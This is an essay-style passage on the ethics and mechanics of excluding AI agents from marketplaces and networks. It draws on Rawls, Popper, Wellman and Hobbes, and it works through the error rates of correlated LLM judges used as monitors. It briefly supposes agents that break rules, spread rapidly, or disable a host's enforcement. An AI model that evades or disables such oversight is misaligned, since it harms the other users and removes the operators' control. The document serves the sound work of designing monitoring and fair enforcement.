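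Rawls has two reasons for patience with an intolerant sect, and both are weaker for AI agents. He expects people who benefit from just institutions to become attached to them over time, so the sect tends to lose its intolerance. An agent may not change this way if its operator fixes its goal or if it remembers nothing between tasks. Rawls also assumes that the sect doesn't start too strong or grow too fast, but software can spread much faster than a religion. If hostile agents start as 1 percent of the members and double their share every day, they become a majority within six days.

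However, Rawls demands so much evidence because freedom of conscience is a basic liberty of citizens. Exclusion by a host usually takes away something less important, such as access to one marketplace, so a host can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government could, especially if the exclusion is short. Other philosophers would ask governments to tolerate more than Rawls does. In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, McKinnon (2013) argues that a liberal state should tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability.

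Karl Popper famously claimed that unlimited tolerance destroys tolerance, because the intolerant will destroy a tolerant society that doesn't defend itself. The longer passage in Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015) is more cautious. Popper thinks it unwise to suppress intolerant views as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check, but he claims a right to use force because the intolerant may refuse to argue at all. *On the Paradox of Tolerance* argues that many readers miss this condition and treat Popper as opposing tolerance for any intolerant view. Mounk notes in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* that Popper barely returned to the subject, so he left little guidance on how to apply the condition.

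A host can judge an AI agent better by whether its conduct improves after a warning or a penalty than by its willingness to argue. An agent built on a language model can discuss a rule politely while breaking it, and a simple trading program that can't discuss anything may obey every rule. Waiting to see how an agent responds to a penalty is too late if the agent can disable the host's enforcement, so the host has to stop such an agent earlier.

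For Rawls and Popper, then, a hostile aim justifies exclusion only when it poses a real danger. An agent that wants a marketplace to fail poses little danger if it can only read public listings, but with administrator rights it could ruin the marketplace in minutes. A host that knows of such an aim should at least refuse the agent any permission that would let it do serious damage. If the system can't limit permissions this way, the host has good reason to refuse the agent entry.

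### Does a host need a reason at all?

A company might argue that it can deal with whomever it likes and owes nobody an explanation. *Immigration and freedom of association* (Wellman, 2008) makes a similar argument for states. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Debating the Ethics of Immigration* sets out the argument's three premises: legitimate states have a right to self-determination, self-determination includes freedom of association, and freedom of association includes the right not to associate. Wellman concludes that a state may turn away anyone who wants to immigrate.

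Sarah Fine replied to Wellman in 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* cites her in support of the view that a group's right to exclude is limited by the harm exclusion does to outsiders. In Wellman's later book with Phillip Cole, Wellman defends a nearly absolute right to close borders and Cole nearly absolutely rejects closed borders. The book's reviewer finds both positions too blunt.

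The strength of the right not to associate seems to depend on the group's purpose. The encyclopedia gives the example of a chess club, which may exclude people who come only to spoil other members' games. It contrasts this with the Little Rock Nine, Black students whom guards turned away from a school. These students wanted an education, and the company of those who rejected them mattered little, so the right not to associate was a poor reason to keep them out.

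Most AI agents also join shared systems to complete tasks, not to associate with other agents. A shopping agent is there to buy groceries, and it matters little to the other shoppers whether they associate with it. Wellman's argument therefore suits a small group of operators choosing partners for a joint project better than a large marketplace. Five fishing companies may choose whom to invite into a joint venture, but they need a separate argument to keep a sixth company off a lake they don't own.

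### When there is nowhere else to go

According to the encyclopedia, a person whom everyone shuns loses important goods, even though each person who shuns them is only exercising a right to exclude. Brownlee (2015), in *Freedom of Association*, argues that people may refuse to associate only if others don't need their contribution, because basic social needs come first.

These arguments concern human needs, so they don't show that an AI agent has a claim of its own to be let in, though its user may have one. A seller whose agent loses access to one of ten similar marketplaces can move to another, but a seller whose agent loses access to the only payment network may have to close the business. A system is *essential* if the agent's user can't get the same service elsewhere at a reasonable cost.

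Hosts can make exclusion much more serious by sharing a blocklist. Suppose each of ten marketplaces wrongly excludes 5 percent of honest agents. If their mistakes are independent, there is practically no chance that all ten will exclude the same honest agent. If all ten copy one list with the same error rate, 5 percent of honest agents are shut out of all ten. Each host should therefore review the evidence itself before it acts on a shared entry.

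A harmful agent may also do the most damage in an essential system, since the failure of a payment network hurts more people than the failure of a chess club. The host can limit what an agent may do while leaving the user some way to get the service. For example, it could let the agent read balances but leave payments to the user, as some banks do, or let the user switch to a different agent. A host without such a fallback needs stronger evidence to exclude an agent and should offer a faster appeal. A host can exclude agents more freely when users have good alternatives to its system, provided it follows its published rules.

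### What exclusion is for

A host can exclude an agent to protect the system, to deter violations, to punish a wrong, or to show that a rule still matters. How long the exclusion should last depends on the host's purpose.

| Purpose | How long exclusion should last | When the agent may return |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Until the danger is over | The operator shows that it has fixed the fault |
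| Deterrence | Long enough that violations don't pay | The operator has lost at least the amount needed to deter |
| Punishment | In proportion to the wrong | Whoever was to blame has served the penalty |
| Expression of the rule | Only as long as it takes to make the point | The operator has publicly accepted the rule |

Suppose a software fault makes an agent reveal customers' addresses, and the operator repairs it within an hour. If the host only wants protection, it should readmit the agent as soon as the repair passes a test. If the operator had saved money by skipping tests, the host might need to exclude the agent for longer as a deterrent. If the fault is still there after a 30-day suspension, the operator may have lost enough money to be deterred, but the host still has to keep the agent out.

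A host that catches fewer violations needs longer suspensions to deter them, just as it needs larger deposits. If a violation gains an agent 20, access is worth 5 a day and the host catches half of all violations, the suspension has to last at least eight days, because 0.5 × 5 × 8 = 20. If the host catches only a tenth, the suspension has to last at least 40 days.

A threat can be useful to make but harmful to carry out. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom makes himself ignore all threats so that the other can't enslave him. The other then threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. Parfit argues that it was rational for the first man to become someone who ignores threats, but would be irrational for him to refuse the coconut. A host could face a milder version of this problem if its rule is to expel any agent after three violations, and an agent that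 has just committed its third holds the only copy of a shared project's files. The host should save the files before it expels the agent, even if the delay makes its next threat a little less credible.

Punishment is the hardest purpose to apply to an AI agent, because it requires someone who is to blame. Often this is an operator who ordered the violation or was careless. If the operator took reasonable care, the host may have nobody to punish, although it can still exclude the agent for protection. Even when someone is to blame, Hobbes thinks a penalty should serve only to correct the offender or guide others, and that those who impose it should consider future good rather than past evil.

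A host rarely needs a long exclusion to express a rule. A public notice describing the violation may be enough. In Chen's experiments, a reprimand from the group did more than an apology to restore a victim's attachment to the group.

### How sure a host has to be

Suppose a host checks 1,000 agents, of which 100 have broken a rule. Its judge catches 90 percent of the offenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The judge flags 90 offenders and 45 innocent agents, so a flagged agent has a 67 percent chance (90/135) of being guilty. If the host expelled every flagged agent, it would expel one innocent agent for every two offenders.

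A flag is even weaker evidence of guilt when fewer agents break the rule. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents had broken it, the same judge would flag 9 offenders and about 50 innocent agents, so only about 15 percent of the flagged agents would be guilty.

A second judge helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first judge's. In the original example, the first judge flagged 90 offenders and 45 innocent agents. The second would also flag 81 of those offenders but only about 2 of the innocent agents, so an agent flagged by both would have a 97 percent chance of being guilty.

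AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed in the main test, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

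More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. For ten judges built from five smaller models, the correlation was 0.21, so the ten gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

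If two judges each flag a share *f* of innocent agents and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both flag the same innocent agent with probability

*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

Replacing *f* with 0.9 in the same formula gives the share of offenders that both catch. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 agents.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Offenders flagged twice | Innocent agents flagged twice | Probability that an agent flagged twice is guilty |
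|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.21 (Hossain's smaller models) | 83 | 11 | 88% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's main test) | 85 | 19 | 82% |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 86 | 26 | 77% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Neither study tested judges on rule violations, so a host's own figures could be higher or lower. But a host that assumes independence might believe that 3 percent of its expulsions are wrong when the true figure is 23 percent.

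Choosing a very different second judge doesn't necessarily solve this, because the second judge also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller ones, but the smaller models were right about 66 percent of the time. If the second judge had that accuracy on both offenders and innocent agents, an agent flagged by both judges would have about a 73 percent chance of being guilty, and 40 of the 100 offenders would escape.

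Changing the type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Human annotators seem to be more independent. By Kohli's measure, they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

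Shared errors can also make a judge too lenient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would also have given, and tend to overrate models from their own provider. A judge might therefore overlook a violation by an agent built on a related model but flag the same conduct by another agent. The paper recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers, which a host could do with past cases.

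Repeated flags from one judge are not independent evidence, because they may all come from the same mistake. Suppose an honest seller describes its goods in an unusual way and the judge misreads this as deception. The judge will probably flag the seller's next ten listings too. Under a rule of expulsion after three violations, the seller would be expelled because of a single mistake by the judge. Before a host counts flags towards expulsion, someone should check at least one of them against other evidence, such as the goods themselves.

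### Who pays for a mistake

When a host wrongly excludes a shopping agent, the agent's user may not get their groceries, while the agent may just stop running. Even a correct exclusion can hurt a user who did nothing wrong, for example if the developer built the agent to ignore a site's rules and didn't tell customers.

A host can reduce this harm by excluding only the agent and still letting its user log in by hand, finish purchases already under way, and withdraw money and data. These measures usually place little burden on the host and don't weaken its protection against the agent. They aren't appropriate when the user ordered the violation, because the user could continue it by hand or through another agent.

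Whether an exclusion is proportionate also depends on how much users lose. Suppose an agent posts too many messages and wastes other members' time worth 10 a day, while its user earns 200 a day through it. Expelling the agent would be disproportionate, because it would lose 200 a day to save 10. It isn't necessary either, since a limit on messages would prevent the same harm without reducing the user's earnings. A host should normally try such milder penalties first, as the communities Ostrom studied did, unless the agent could do serious damage in the meantime.

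### Suspension before a hearing

A host sometimes has to act before it can hear a flagged agent's defense. Suppose it has flagged 135 agents, of which 90 are offenders and 45 are innocent, and hearings take three days. Each active offender does 100 a day in damage, and the user of each suspended innocent agent loses 20 a day. If the host leaves all the agents active until their hearings, the offenders do 90 × 100 × 3 = 27,000 in damage. If it suspends them all, the innocent agents' users lose 45 × 20 × 3 = 2,700. Immediate suspension is better here, even though a third of the flagged agents are innocent.

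If each offender did only 5 a day in damage, the total would be 1,350, and the host should let the agents continue until the hearing. The host should therefore base an emergency suspension on how much damage the agent could do before the hearing, not on how serious the accusation sounds.

Comparing totals doesn't make the result fair to the 45 users who lose out. Rawls rejects taking away some people's liberty merely to give others more. In the first case, the host could compensate these users in full for 2,700 and still prevent ten times that amount in damage. It could also suspend only the dangerous permission, so that an agent accused of false payments could still answer customers' questions.

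An emergency suspension needs a fixed end. If the host hasn't reached a decision by then, it should restore the agent's access unless it can show that the danger remains. Otherwise, a host could make the suspension permanent by never holding a hearing.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

A host should publish its rules before it enforces them and disclose any faults it is willing to overlook. Hobbes argues that if a person's fault is serious enough to release others from an agreement, it should have stopped those others from making the agreement. A marketplace that knowingly admits an agent with a poor test score shouldn't later keep the agent's deposit because of that score, though new misconduct could justify keeping it.

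After an accusation, the host should tell the operator which rule the agent broke, when, and in which transaction. This follows from Rawls's requirement that evidence be acceptable to everyone, since an operator can't assess evidence it can't see. The host can usually show what the agent did without explaining how its monitoring works, which limits the risk of teaching offenders how to avoid detection. Rehm's voters became much less willing to remove a peer when told that removal required such safeguards.

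An appeal is useful only if it can correct the first judge's mistakes. An independent second judge with the error rates above would clear about 43 of the 45 innocent agents. If its errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the first judge's, it would clear only 19. The host should therefore give the appeal to a person, or at least consider evidence that the first judge didn't have. The operator may be able to supply some, such as the agent's instructions and its record of what it did. If the host competes with the agent, as Amazon does with other companies' shopping agents, somebody outside the host company should decide the appeal.

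Human review is expensive, but a host doesn't need it for every flag. If each review costs 50, reviewing all 135 flagged agents costs 6,750. That is too much to spend before a one-day limit on messages, but reasonable if it prevents wrongful expulsions that would cost the 45 innocent users 1,000 each, or 45,000 in total.

### Coming back

Hobbes thinks people should pardon an offender who repents and gives security for the future. For an AI agent, the security matters much more than the repentance, because a language model can easily write a convincing apology. An operator could offer a deposit, show that it has changed the agent, or accept limited permissions for a trial period.

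When a host excludes an agent, it should tell the operator what they have to do to regain access. If the agent broke a rule because of a faulty update, the host might require a repaired version and two weeks with limited permissions. If the operator ordered the agent to commit fraud, a new version would prove little, so the host would need to set conditions for the operator, such as repaying the victims and leaving a larger deposit.

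Permanent exclusion is hard to justify for a single agent, since its operator can change the model or the instructions. It is easier to justify for an operator that has repeatedly used its agents to cheat, or after damage so great that the host can't risk another mistake. Even then, the operator should be able to ask for a review after a fixed period, because by then it may have new owners and the host may have found better ways to limit what an agent can do.
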